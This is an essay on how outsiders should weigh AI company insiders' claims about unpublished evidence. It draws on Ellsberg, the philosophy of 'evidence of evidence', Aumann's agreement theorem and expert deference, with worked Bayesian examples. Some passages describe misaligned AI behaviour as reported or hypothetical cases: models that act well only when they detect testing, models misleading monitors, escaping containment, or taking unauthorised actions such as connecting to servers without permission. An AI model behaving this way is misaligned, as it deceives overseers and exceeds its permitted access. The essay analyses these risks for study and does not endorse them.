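In *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, Ellsberg argued that his experience applied to some degree to nearly every human group, since nearly all expect members to keep some secrets. He thought people keep them partly to protect their careers, but also because they are proud that a prestigious group has trusted them. Breaking that trust means exile, and for at least fifteen years after Ellsberg's trial ended in 1973, almost none of his former colleagues were willing to be found in the same room as him. Employees of the leading AI companies also belong to a small, admired group with access that others envy, and they have contracts to honor. Some of them probably go through something like Ellsberg's two weeks.

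In other ways their situation is better. Ellsberg wrote that classified documents often came out only after twenty or thirty years. By then, hardly anyone would have remembered which critic an official had dismissed. AI companies release models much sooner than that. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* put the usual gap between a capability first existing and its announcement at roughly three to nine months. An insider who dismisses a critic may therefore learn within months which of them was right. Outsiders can also experiment on last year's models, while people outside the government had no way to run experiments on the Vietnam War.

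AI company staff can also check their evidence more easily than Kissinger could check an intelligence report about Hanoi, because they can rerun a test. But rerunning a test shows what a model does and may not show why. *AI creators race to understand their creations* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that leading developers admit they cannot fully control their AI because they do not fully understand it. Insiders may therefore have only a small advantage in explaining why a model behaves as it does.

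### How access can distort judgement

Organisations that keep secrets usually compartmentalise them, giving each piece of information only to the people who need it. Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, told Langer that he had to fight hard to learn about a programme of electronic spying across the Soviet border. When he described it to Kennedy, Kennedy said that the United States would go to war if the Russians did the same. The Russians already knew about it. In an AI company with similar barriers, an employee may have heard only rumours about a model that another team is testing. An outsider who is told "you would agree if you had seen it" could reasonably ask whether the speaker has seen it.

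Colleagues also come to share assumptions. They read the same results, discuss them and learn which interpretations sound naive. People who find the work indefensible tend to refuse the job or resign, as Coxon did, so the opinion of those who remain will be more favourable than the evidence alone would have made it. Shared assumptions could also bias insiders towards alarm. A team that spends every day looking for scheming may see it in an ambiguous log that other researchers would attribute to confusion.

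Managers can then filter what everyone else hears. Some of Mills's sources thought their executives did not grasp how large the risks were. Doubts may have been dropped from reports on their way up, a problem Kistiakowsky described, or the executives may have read the same reports as their staff and judged them differently. Leaders can also tell employees less if they fear how employees would react to a bad result.

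Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the AI Futures Project's essay, argued that pressures like these could leave a company wrongly convinced that its AI is aligned, meaning it has the goals and limits its makers intended. He imagined a company that had secretly built an AI as good as the best people at every kind of intellectual work. To keep the secret, the company would let only a few dozen people check whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries were serious and which remedies were worth adopting. These people would want to believe that the training methods had worked, because they had approved them. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that the people in charge believed to be aligned.

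The system itself might add to insiders' confidence. Kokotajlo distinguished alignment failures that lead an AI to hide the problem from those that do not. If a misaligned model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well then, it will pass about as often as an aligned one, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1. Running the test a thousand more times would not help, because the model would pass each time for the same reason. The people with the most private evidence could then be the most confident and still have almost no evidence about whether the model is aligned.

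This forecast is about a project far more secretive than either company was in late 2026, and Kokotajlo said he was not confident in it. OpenAI had by then published accounts of its own models' failures, and many of Mills's sources were alarmed, which does not fit well with a general drift towards optimism. But Kokotajlo was mainly worried about the few people who make the decisions, and they may be more optimistic than their staff.

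### What an insider still owes an outsider's objection

Ellsberg's question is whether a critic's objection would still stand if she knew everything the insider knows. It is a good way to sort objections, provided that the insider actually answers it.

The Harvard professors raised objections of both kinds when they met Kissinger. He told them that if he could speak off the record, he could explain the President's decision to their satisfaction. They refused. A confidential timetable might have answered their doubt that American troops would still leave Vietnam on schedule. A record of meetings might have corrected the economist Thomas Schelling, who believed that Nixon had not consulted his secretaries of state and defense. But the historian Ernest May said that the policy was tearing the country apart, which he could judge as well as Kissinger could. The physicist Gerald Holton objected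 to the idea that the end justified the means. Secret information about troop movements could not have answered him, because he would have objected even if the plan was working.

Suppose a critic of an AI company says that no current model could carry out a long cyberattack without human help. An insider who has watched an unreleased model do it in a test can continue to disagree. She should still explain as much as her contract allows, including at least that she saw the result herself and which part of the objection it answers. If the critic instead says that the test was badly designed, the insider has to check the log, since the critic may have told her something she did not know.

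Other objections don't depend on the log. A critic may accept every claim about what a model can do and still doubt that it would lead to catastrophe, or that governments would fail to react in time. She may think that a private company has no right to take the risk on everyone else's behalf. Insiders can answer these objections without revealing secrets, so they should either do so or change their minds.

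When an insider cannot tell whether her evidence would change the critic's view, she can sometimes ask without disclosing it. She might say, "Suppose a model misled its monitors in one run out of fifty. What would you conclude?" A very specific question gives the secret away, and the critic cannot inspect an imaginary log for flaws. But the insider no longer has to guess what the critic would say, which Ellsberg had seen officials give up trying to do.

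## What a report of unseen evidence is worth

An insider can sometimes test a critic's view with a hypothetical result. More often, someone tells outsiders that alarming or reassuring results exist but doesn't show them the results. An outsider might answer that she can only weigh the evidence she has, which is someone's word. Whether this is a good answer depends on whether a report of evidence is itself evidence.

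### Evidence of evidence

In 2007 Richard Feldman proposed that "evidence of evidence is evidence", meaning that evidence that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim. Eder and Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, quote his example of two detectives on the same case. One has evidence against Lefty, the other has evidence against Righty, and only one of the suspects can be guilty. Each detective is reasonably confident until they hear about the other's evidence. If the evidence against each suspect is equally strong, Feldman thought, both detectives should then suspend judgement, even though neither has read the other's file.

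People rely on this principle all the time. In *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, Tal and Comesaña imagine a news item about researchers who have found strong evidence linking cancer to frequent mobile phone use. Other things being equal, a reader should become considerably more confident of the link, even without knowing what the evidence is.

Taken literally, however, the principle is false, as Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, showed with a pack of cards. Someone draws a card at random and shows it to John. You know that John has seen it, and you learn only that it is black. In this debate, evidence for a claim usually means anything that makes the claim more probable. The counterexample then goes as follows:

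1. The chance that John saw the ace of spades was 1 in 52, and is now 1 in 26. So you have evidence that John knows the card is the ace of spades.
2. If John knows that, he has conclusive evidence that the card is an ace.
3. So you have evidence that John has evidence that the card is an ace.
4. But the chance of an ace was 4 in 52 and is now 2 in 26, which is the same. So you have no evidence that the card is an ace.

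This happens because learning that the card is black doubles the chance of each black ace but rules out the red aces, and these effects cancel exactly.

In a later, weaker version, Feldman proposed that if you have evidence that someone has evidence for a claim, then something in your evidence supports the claim. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, replied that this is true but trivial. If you know that a card is black, you can infer that it is "black or an ace". Taken alone, that weaker statement raises the chance of an ace from 1 in 13 to 1 in 7. But you can make the same kind of inference from any fact to support any claim you are unsure of, so the principle doesn't help you decide whether to change your mind.

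Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, found a more useful repair. Let R be what you hear, G the statement that somebody has good evidence, and C the claim in dispute. Roche's condition is that once you know whether G is true, R must not count against C:

P(C | G and R) ≥ P(C | G)

P(C | not-G and R) ≥ P(C | not-G)

The vertical bar means "given". If R makes G more probable, G makes C more probable, and both lines hold, then R must make C more probable. Roche calls the condition set by the two lines screening-off. The second line fails in the card example. If you know only that the card is not the ace of spades, the chance of an ace is 3 in 51, or about 6 per cent. If you also know that it is black, the only ace left is the ace of clubs, and the chance drops to 1 in 25, or 4 per cent.

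Ordinary testimony usually meets the condition. In Roche's example, you doubt that your department is meeting at 3:30 today, because yesterday the head of department sent an email announcing a meeting for 4:30 tomorrow. You then learn that John, a trusted colleague, is confident that the meeting is at 3:30 today. The time may have changed, or John may know that the email had a typo. You don't know what his evidence is, but his confidence makes it more likely that he has some. His confidence also gives you no reason to doubt that the meeting is today, whether or not his evidence is good. You should therefore become more confident that it is today.

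Tal and Comesaña preferred a different repair. They argued that it matters whether any evidence for the claim exists, not whether a particular person has a particular piece of it. They imagined researchers who all announce that they have found excellent evidence for a claim, then die before telling anyone what it is. Their announcement still seems to support the claim. On Tal and Comesaña's principle, evidence that there is evidence for a claim supports that claim unless it also defeats the support, as when you learn that there is evidence for the claim but that the claim is false.

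This principle handles the card example, but it has counterexamples. McCutcheon's *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña* describes a lottery with five balls of unequal weight. News about the draw makes it more likely that strong evidence for a claim exists, and it doesn't defeat that evidence, yet the probability of the claim stays at one quarter. Roche had already objected to the principle in a reply also called *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, which showed that any adequate condition has to rule out the kind of cancelling that happens with the cards. Screening-off always does this, though it is stricter than necessary.

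### Applying the principle to insiders

Roche's version is the one that supports moving one's view towards an insider's. Suppose an employee says that internal tests show the company cannot contain its new model. Her statement makes it more likely that the tests do show this, provided she would be less likely to say so if they didn't. If the tests do show it, the company is more likely to be unable to contain the model. And in most cases her speaking out is no sign that the model is safe. An outsider who accepts these three points should become more worried, even without seeing the tests.

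An insider's report of alarming evidence can make a listener less worried when the company controls what its staff may say. Suppose a company lets employees describe only the AI escapes it has already made impossible to repeat. An employee's account of an escape would then be evidence both that it happened and that the company has fixed the problem. Someone who already knew about the escape from another source would become less worried on hearing the employee's account. Outsiders therefore need to know something about the rules insiders speak under, as well as whether they are telling the truth.

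Eder and Brössel reached a similar result by comparing what the two people know. They assumed that both reason in the same way and that neither has false evidence. If the other person has all your evidence and more, you should be as confident in a claim as she is. If each of you has evidence the other lacks, the fact that she has evidence for a claim may not support it. In their example, a detective named Melina has refused to look at the police chief's evidence because she knows that the chief is having a secret affair with Lefty. A colleague who worked with the chief then tells her that they have found evidence against Righty. Melina can reasonably keep her opinion, because she already has strong evidence against Lefty and the affair explains why the chief would turn up evidence against someone else.

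An outsider who knew of a fault in the company's containment test could do the same. The mere possibility of a fault is a reason to give the report less weight, but not to disregard it.

John Biro and Fabio Lampert reject the principle altogether in *“Peer Disagreement” and Evidence of Evidence*. They argue that when someone tells you he has evidence, you learn only that he believes he has it. Suppose a respected colleague says that Lyndon Johnson was behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They write that until you see his evidence, you have good reason to think he is a crank. You would have to examine the evidence yourself to know that it supports his claim. They accept that it can be sensible to defer to someone better placed, but they call this relying on authority, not having evidence.

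Biro and Lampert's example is persuasive mainly because people often make claims about the Kennedy assassination without good evidence, so the likelihood ratio of such a claim is close to 1. The theory was also improbable to begin with. A historian who said the same thing after reading newly opened government files would deserve more attention, even before anyone else had seen the files. The philosopher John Hardwig took a position similar to Biro and Lampert's on expert testimony. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, used the theorem behind Roche's condition to argue that Hardwig was wrong. The remaining dispute is largely about the word "evidence". Someone deciding how worried to be about a model needs to know whether a report should change her estimate, and Biro and Lampert allow that it sometimes should.

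An outsider may have read every public study correctly and still have to change her estimate, because the insider's report tells her about a test that was not in any of them. Philosophers often treat disagreement as a sign that you have misjudged your own evidence. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that it can also be ordinary evidence about the question itself, and that overlooking this has made it seem easier to keep your original view than it is.

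### Reaching agreement without showing the evidence

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that counts even more strongly against people who stand firm because the evidence is private. If two people have the same prior for a claim, and their current credences in it are common knowledge, then those credences must be equal. A prior is the credence someone has before taking account of the evidence in question. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two people have quite different evidence and never show it to each other.

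Aumann illustrated it with a coin that may be biased. Two people start out thinking every degree of bias is equally likely, so both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50 per cent. Each then tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and raises the estimate to 2/3, while the other gets tails and lowers it to 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out how the other's toss landed. Both then know there was one head and one tail, so they return to 50 per cent.

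To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's credence is 70 per cent and Bob's is 40 per cent. Ann may know more than the facts that are common knowledge between them, but her credence must be 70 per cent in every situation those facts leave open, because otherwise her credence would not be common knowledge. The probability of the claim given those facts alone is an average of the credences Ann might have in those situations, so it is also 70 per cent. The same reasoning applied to Bob gives 40 per cent. But two people with the same prior must assign the same probability given the same facts, so the disagreement is impossible.

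Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. In an example from Aumann, there are four equally likely scenarios, I to IV, and the claim is true in I and IV. Ann can tell only whether the true scenario is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob can tell only whether it is IV. The true scenario is I, so Ann's credence is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence. But Bob has not ruled out scenario III, in which Ann would be unsure of his credence, so their credences are not common knowledge.

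Ann and Bob now take turns announcing their credences. Bob announces 1/3, from which Ann learns that the scenario is not IV. If it were III, Ann would now know it, and her credence would fall to zero. But she announces 1/2, so Bob can rule out III as well, and he moves to 1/2. They now agree, although neither has described what they saw and Ann has only stated her original credence.

The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that exchanges like this always end in agreement if the two people have common priors and can each receive only a finite number of different pieces of information. They also showed that both people can repeat the same conflicting figures for any finite number of rounds before they agree. Each repetition still rules something out, as Ann's did.

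People can agree without having learned everything they could from each other's evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob each see one of two fair coins, and the question is whether both coins landed the same way. Each says 50 per cent, so they agree, but if they described their coins they would know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. In their model, people who exchange figures immediately reach, with probability 1, the credence they would have reached by sharing their evidence. This can work because different evidence almost always leads to slightly different exact figures. An employee who says only that she is "very worried" conveys much less than an exact figure would.

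The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, call someone's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Not having seen a person's evidence is therefore a poor reason to ignore their opinion. In the coin example, both people had to change their views even though neither showed the other anything. Likewise, an insider has poor reason to ignore outsiders' opinions just because they haven't seen the results. If two reasonable people still disagree after telling each other what they think, one of the theorem's other assumptions must have failed, because unshared evidence alone cannot explain the disagreement.

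### Which assumptions fail

Insiders and outsiders probably do not have common priors. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann was less sure, because people who respect each other often disagree about probabilities. He suggested that such people might suspect each other of systematic bias, and credited the psychologist Amos Tversky with the idea that people may disregard unpleasant information. Some people expected trouble from AI long before the current tests existed, and some of them chose their employers for that reason. An insider's high credence may therefore come partly from an opinion she held before she was hired.

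Insiders and outsiders may also reason differently from the same facts. Eder and Brössel point out that patients often know more than their physicians about an injury, such as where it hurts and how badly an ankle bent. Physicians ask for these details and apply their own training to them, and rarely adopt the patient's opinion about what is wrong. An outsider who is better than an insider at interpreting a certain kind of test would want to do the same, but the company may not give her the details.

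Aumann's two people must also report their credences honestly and trust each other's reports. Outsiders have reason to wonder whether an insider is exaggerating or holding back, and insiders may suspect that a public critic has a reputation to protect. Even an honest insider's credence cannot become common knowledge if the outsider doubts the report.

But common knowledge is the assumption that fails most clearly. An anonymous employee talks to a journalist, who prints a sentence or two. The employee and the readers don't learn each other's credences, so the repeated exchange that would bring those credences together never starts.

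Outsiders also can't tell how much evidence an insider's opinion rests on. Aumann illustrated this difficulty by having his two people each toss the coin four times. One gets three heads and the other gets three tails. With the same prior as before, their credences are 2/3 and 1/3, as they were after one toss each. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may be inclined to give more weight to their own tosses. An employee who says that a model will probably escape may have read one odd transcript or the results of several hundred runs.

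The failed assumptions don't justify ignoring the report. Aumann thought some revision was certainly called for even when neither person knew how many tosses the other had made. Without the assumptions, the two people are no longer guaranteed to end up with the same credence. But an outsider who doesn't share an insider's prior can still start from her own and update it on the report, as in the example of the colleague and the rain.

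### Putting numbers on one report

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company cannot contain its new model in tests. An employee then says that it cannot. The outsider thinks he would be 80 per cent likely to say this if it were true and 20 per cent likely if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Multiplying her prior odds of 1:4 by 4 gives even odds, so her credence rises to 50 per cent.

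Now suppose that the employee raises the alarm readily. He would make the same claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false, a ratio of 1.5. Her odds become 1.5 to 4, and her credence rises only to about 27 per cent.

If 100 companies were in this position and 20 of them could not contain their models, the more careful employee would give her 16 true alarms from those 20 and 16 false ones from the other 80, so half the alarms would be true. The one readier to raise an alarm would give her 18 true alarms and 48 false ones, so only 18 out of 66, or about 27 per cent, would be true. The second employee's alarm is weaker evidence, even though he misses fewer real failures.

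How likely a false alarm is depends a great deal on what the speaker stands to gain or lose by speaking. But even the weaker report raises the outsider's credence from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent. To leave it unchanged, she would have to think the employee just as likely to raise the alarm if the company could contain the model. She may have reason to think that about a particular speaker, but not having seen the test doesn't give her one.

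### Many reports of the same test

One report with a ratio of 1.5 does little, but many such reports could do a lot if they were independent. Mills's article drew on more than two dozen people. Suppose that 24 employees independently say that the company cannot contain the model, and that each report has a ratio of 1.5. The outsider could then multiply the ratios to get about 17,000, which would raise her credence from 20 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

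She may only multiply them in this way if each report would be just as likely whatever the other employees said, once it is settled whether the company can contain the model. That is not so if all 24 are talking about the same internal test. Suppose the test gives an alarming result 90 per cent of the time when the company cannot contain the model and 30 per cent of the time when it can. Its own likelihood ratio is 3. Suppose also that each employee raises the alarm 95 per cent of the time after an alarming result and 45 per cent of the time after a reassuring one, and that they know nothing else relevant about the model. Then the probability that any one of them raises the alarm is

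if the company cannot contain the model: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9

if it can: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.6

This is the employee with a ratio of 1.5 again. When a second employee says the same thing, the outsider becomes more confident that the test result was alarming, and after hearing from all 24 she can be practically certain. But even then she knows no more than if she had seen the result herself, and the result has a ratio of 3. That raises her odds from 1:4 to at most 3:4, so her credence cannot rise above about 43 per cent, however many more people tell her.

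| Employees who raise the alarm | Credence if their reports are independent | Credence if all rest on the one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 36% | 34% |
| 5 | 65% | 42% |
| 10 | 94% | 43% |
| 24 | over 99.9% | 43% |

The table applies only if everyone the outsider could have heard from raised the alarm. If a journalist had asked 100 such employees and only 24 had raised the alarm, the silence of the other 76 would be strong evidence that the test result was reassuring.

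Eder and Brössel give a general formula for combining two pieces of evidence. In terms of likelihood ratios, it is

combined ratio = first ratio × second ratio × dependence factor

To get the dependence factor, we divide the probability that both pieces of evidence occur by what it would be if they were independent. We do this once assuming the claim is true and once assuming it is false, then divide the first result by the second. In the example, if the company cannot contain the model, two employees both raise the alarm with probability 0.8325. Independence would give 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so the first result is 0.8325 / 0.81, or 1.028. If the company can contain the model, the probabilities are 0.4125 and 0.36, so the second result is 1.146. The dependence factor is 1.028 / 1.146, or about 0.897, which lowers the likelihood ratio of the two reports together from 2.25 to 2.02.

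The factor can also be greater than 1, so that two reports are worth more together than separately. Eder and Brössel describe two lazy referees who divide up the review of a research project. One looks only at its publications and the other at everything else, and both conclude that the project has gone well. Eder and Brössel think the agreement should make each referee considerably more confident, because it would be surprising for such different kinds of evidence to both indicate success if the project had gone badly.

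Outsiders would therefore learn more from the number of tests than from the number of people who were worried. If the company ran another independent test that also had a ratio of 3, and an outsider knew that both results were alarming, her odds would be 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 per cent. The second test would raise her odds more than any number of additional employees describing the first. Employees who have used the model themselves, or have seen it fail in another setting, also add evidence beyond the shared result. Mills's sources were familiar with debates at two companies, so they were probably not all relying on a single test, but readers cannot tell from her article how many separate results lay behind what they told her.

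## Deferring to insiders when insiders disagree

An outsider who multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio treats an insider's report as one reason among others. The public studies she has read still count, because they set the odds she started from. If she defers to the insider instead, her own judgment of those studies no longer matters. People often defer to doctors and pharmacists in this way. But AI company insiders disagree about some of the most important questions, so anyone who wants to defer to them has to decide which ones to follow.

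### Letting an authority's belief replace your reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave a well-known defence of deference in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that if you recognise someone as an authority on a question, that person's belief gives you a reason that replaces your other reasons for belief on that question, rather than adding to them. This is called pre-emption. On her account, you may treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself.

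Zagzebski adapted the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used the example of an arbitrator. Two people in a dispute give the arbitrator their reasons and agree to accept her ruling. Her ruling already takes account of those reasons, so weighing them again alongside it would count them twice. An insider who has studied the public research is like the arbitrator, because his judgment already reflects that research. But if he hasn't read the studies an outsider relies on, and she sets them aside to defer to him, she ignores evidence that he never weighed.

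The main argument for pre-emption is that second-guessing a more reliable person makes you less accurate. Suppose an insider is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions on unreleased models, an outsider is right about 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 questions they will disagree about 34, and the insider will be right in 27 of those and the outsider in 7. If the outsider always follows the insider, she will be right 90 times. If she keeps her own view in half of the disagreements, without knowing which ones the insider got wrong, she will be right only 80 times.

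This shows that she should side with him, but she still needs her own judgement to know how confident to be in his. He is right in 27 of the 34 cases where they disagree, or about 79 per cent, and in 63 of the 66 where they agree, or about 95 per cent. She can also be right in more than 90 of the 100 cases if she can recognise some of his mistakes, for example because she knows that a certain kind of test is faulty.

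Grundmann's *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* applies pre-emption to peers as well. In his main example, Truthie and Fawlty split a restaurant bill in their heads. Truthie correctly gets $43 each, and Fawlty gets $45. In past disagreements, they have been right equally often. Grundmann thinks Truthie should now suspend judgement. If she only added Fawlty's answer to her other evidence, she could keep her belief, because the figures on the bill prove that the answer is $43, however many opinions she adds. He concludes that the disagreement requires her to set her own calculation aside, as she would if she learned that a drug had probably impaired her arithmetic.

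An insider's report usually gives an outsider much less reason to set her own thinking aside. Truthie and Fawlty are looking at the same bill, so one of them must have made a mistake. An insider and an outsider who have read different things can disagree without either being mistaken. Sometimes the insider does know something that weakens the outsider's evidence, such as that models usually recognise the kind of test she relies on. Grundmann describes a similar case, in which a museum visitor thinks an object is red until someone tells her that it is under red lights. But he accepts that the visitor can add this fact to what she already knows, and an outsider could do the same with what the insider tells her about the test.

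Lackey rejects pre-emption even for real experts. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), she argued that it leaves people with no way to resist an authority who says something outrageous. If a believer's trusted pastor tells her that women are inferior to men, pre-emption requires her to set aside her own reasons for thinking otherwise. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey added that pre-emption makes people easy to exploit, because an expert who means them harm can rely on them to distrust their own suspicions.

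A defender of pre-emption can reply that the believer has to set aside only her reasons about the question itself, and may still use any reason to doubt that the pastor is an authority. But an absurd claim is often the best sign that someone is not an authority, and she can recognise it as absurd only by using her own views on the question.

Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, who offer evidence, explain it and answer questions, while the person they advise makes up her own mind. Insiders who withhold evidence will find this hard to do, since their contracts may prevent them from explaining the most important part. But an insider who explains what he can gives outsiders more to evaluate than one who only announces a conclusion.

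### Whether better evidence makes someone an authority

A ship's lookout has a better view than anyone on deck. If he reports a vessel to the north, the captain can reasonably believe him without knowing his track record, because spotting a ship takes little skill. If he adds that the vessel is hostile, the captain would want to know whether he can recognise flags and has been right about such things before.

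Insiders are in a similar position. An employee who watched a model connect to a server without permission is an authority on whether it did so, even if nobody has recorded how good his judgement is. An outsider working from public papers would do much worse at finding out what happened in that test, so the employee easily meets Zagzebski's condition. But access alone does not make him an authority when he says that the model was scheming, or that no company will learn to control its successors. Truthie and Fawlty know how good they are at arithmetic because they have compared answers many times, and outsiders seldom have a comparable record of an insider's forecasts.

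Zagzebski's condition also compares only believing the authority with working the matter out alone, but an outsider can combine what the insider says with what she already knows. When the insider has results she hasn't seen and she has read public studies he hasn't, combining the two should work better than either alternative. The best reason not to try is that people are bad at it. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 that people tended to give an adviser's opinion too little weight compared with their own. An outsider who knows she does this might reasonably move further towards an insider's view than feels natural, particularly about what happened in a test.

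### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he described five kinds of evidence she could use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- whether other experts agree
- the experts' credentials, and what others qualified to judge them think of them
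- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman was thinking of laypeople who lack the training to follow a technical argument. When the evidence is hidden, even a leading AI researcher at a university is in their position, and some of Goldman's tests work less well.

Secrecy weakens comparisons of experts' arguments most. Goldman thought that a layperson who could not follow the details might still notice which expert had an answer to every objection. But an insider can answer any objection by saying that unpublished results refute it, and his contract may keep him from answering a weak one, so an outsider can learn little about who is right from whether he answers. Comparing arguments still works normally for claims that do not depend on unpublished results, such as the claim that people could not reliably supervise a model smarter than themselves.

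Agreement among insiders is still useful if it is independent. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing to his word if they would repeat whatever he said. Similarly, twenty employees describing the same test add little to one employee's account. Agreement between companies is worth more, since OpenAI's staff cannot normally read Anthropic's logs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. But the signatories agreed only that such tools should exist, a view someone could reach from published research alone, and they acknowledged in the letter that it was hard to predict how much automation would speed up AI progress.

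In most sciences, credentials come from people who have read the candidate's work. At a company, a job title mainly shows that someone was in a position to see what was going on, and sometimes it doesn't show even that. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalled a few months in a junior role in 2022 and 2023. He called Anthropic an organisation with "many silos and secrets" and said he had very little idea of what was happening there overall. A reader told only that he was a former Anthropic employee might have expected him to know much more. If a source is anonymous, readers cannot check the title either and have to trust the reporter.

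Outsiders can examine an insider's interests without seeing any test results, although those interests may conflict with one another. They can also often judge an insider's track record when the evidence is secret. Goldman's example was an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A layperson who cannot check the calculation can still see whether the eclipse happens. Outsiders can check insiders' predictions about what models will do in the same way, if the predictions are dated and specific.

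### Where insiders agree and where they split

Outsiders can also learn about the hidden evidence from where the people who have seen it agree and disagree. Mills's sources described similar problems controlling the newest models but disagreed about whether anyone could fix them. We would expect this pattern if the evidence showed that current methods were failing but left open whether better ones were possible.

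The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reporter writing about alarm at AI companies will mostly hear from alarmed people. The split is more informative. Colleagues can discuss results with each other much more freely than with outsiders, so by Aumann's theorem they should come closer to agreeing if they share a prior. Different priors could explain why they still disagree, and so could the silos Vendrov described. If only one team had seen a decisive result, its members might all agree while the company remained divided. An outsider could tell these explanations apart if she knew whether opinion split along team lines, but Mills did not report which teams her sources worked on.

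Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt locked in a race. Both companies had very capable models, and both had seen their models take unauthorised actions outside the company. If he was right, the difference probably had more to do with the kind of people each company hired and how they talked about risk than with the companies' test results. This is one person's impression, though, and he may have known different kinds of colleagues at the two companies.

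### Why senior staff might be more concerned

Two Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of Coxon's statement. One, Samuel Marks, leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan quotes the remark without supporting figures.

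If Marks is right, the obvious explanation is that senior staff see more, and what they see is alarming. They may read reports from several teams and learn about failures that junior employees never hear of. The pattern would then be good evidence that the hidden results are worse than the public ones.

But the company also attracted worried people from the beginning, and those who joined early have had more time to rise. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. When Vendrov was being recruited in 2022, a co-founder talked to him at length about how to make AI go well, and a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. Most people who thought AI was an ordinary product would have found this unusual for a job interview.

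Suppose 80 per cent of early recruits were very worried about AI when they arrived, compared with 40 per cent of later ones, and nobody has changed their mind since. If early recruits make up 60 per cent of senior staff and 10 per cent of junior staff, then 64 per cent of senior staff and 44 per cent of junior staff will be very worried. Concern would rise with seniority even though nobody had learned anything from private evidence.

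Later recruits may bring their concern with them too. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described working since 2019 on a team that studied, among other things, whether advanced AI would come soon and whether it would be bad. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025, so his interest in the risks can't have come from what he saw there.

Seniority might also change what people think about. An engineer who spends the day speeding up one part of a system has less reason to think about extinction than someone who decides whether to train the next model. And Marks works on safety, so the senior people he knows best may be more worried than other senior people.

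Several employees told Mills almost the opposite, that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both accounts could be true if Marks was thinking of senior researchers, if executives are worried but act in ways their staff find reckless, or if the accounts describe different companies. An outsider still cannot simply defer to the most senior people, assuming they know the most, when some of their own employees think they have misunderstood the situation.

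The other employee who supported Coxon was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Nolan compared this with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Those researchers answered before any of the models now causing concern existed, and most worked outside the companies that would build them.

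The figures are not quite comparable. Hubinger's covers only ten years and the survey's had no time limit, so his is more pessimistic. Before he joined Anthropic, he had also published work on how trained systems could acquire unintended goals. An outsider would need to know what figure he would have given then to tell how much the private evidence changed his mind. Even so, people with no inside access had reached roughly similar numbers from public arguments, so outsiders cannot infer from a figure like his alone that the unpublished results are alarming.

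### How far private evidence explains the gap in expectations

The best data on how insiders' expectations differ from the public's come from two polls that Anthropic ran in August 2026. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and Anthropic employees largely the same questions. In one set of questions, respondents estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. They were to consider only what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI for it.

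The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but they expected very different things by 2030.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% of those with jobs | 75% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job | 5% of those with jobs | over half |
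| Say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |

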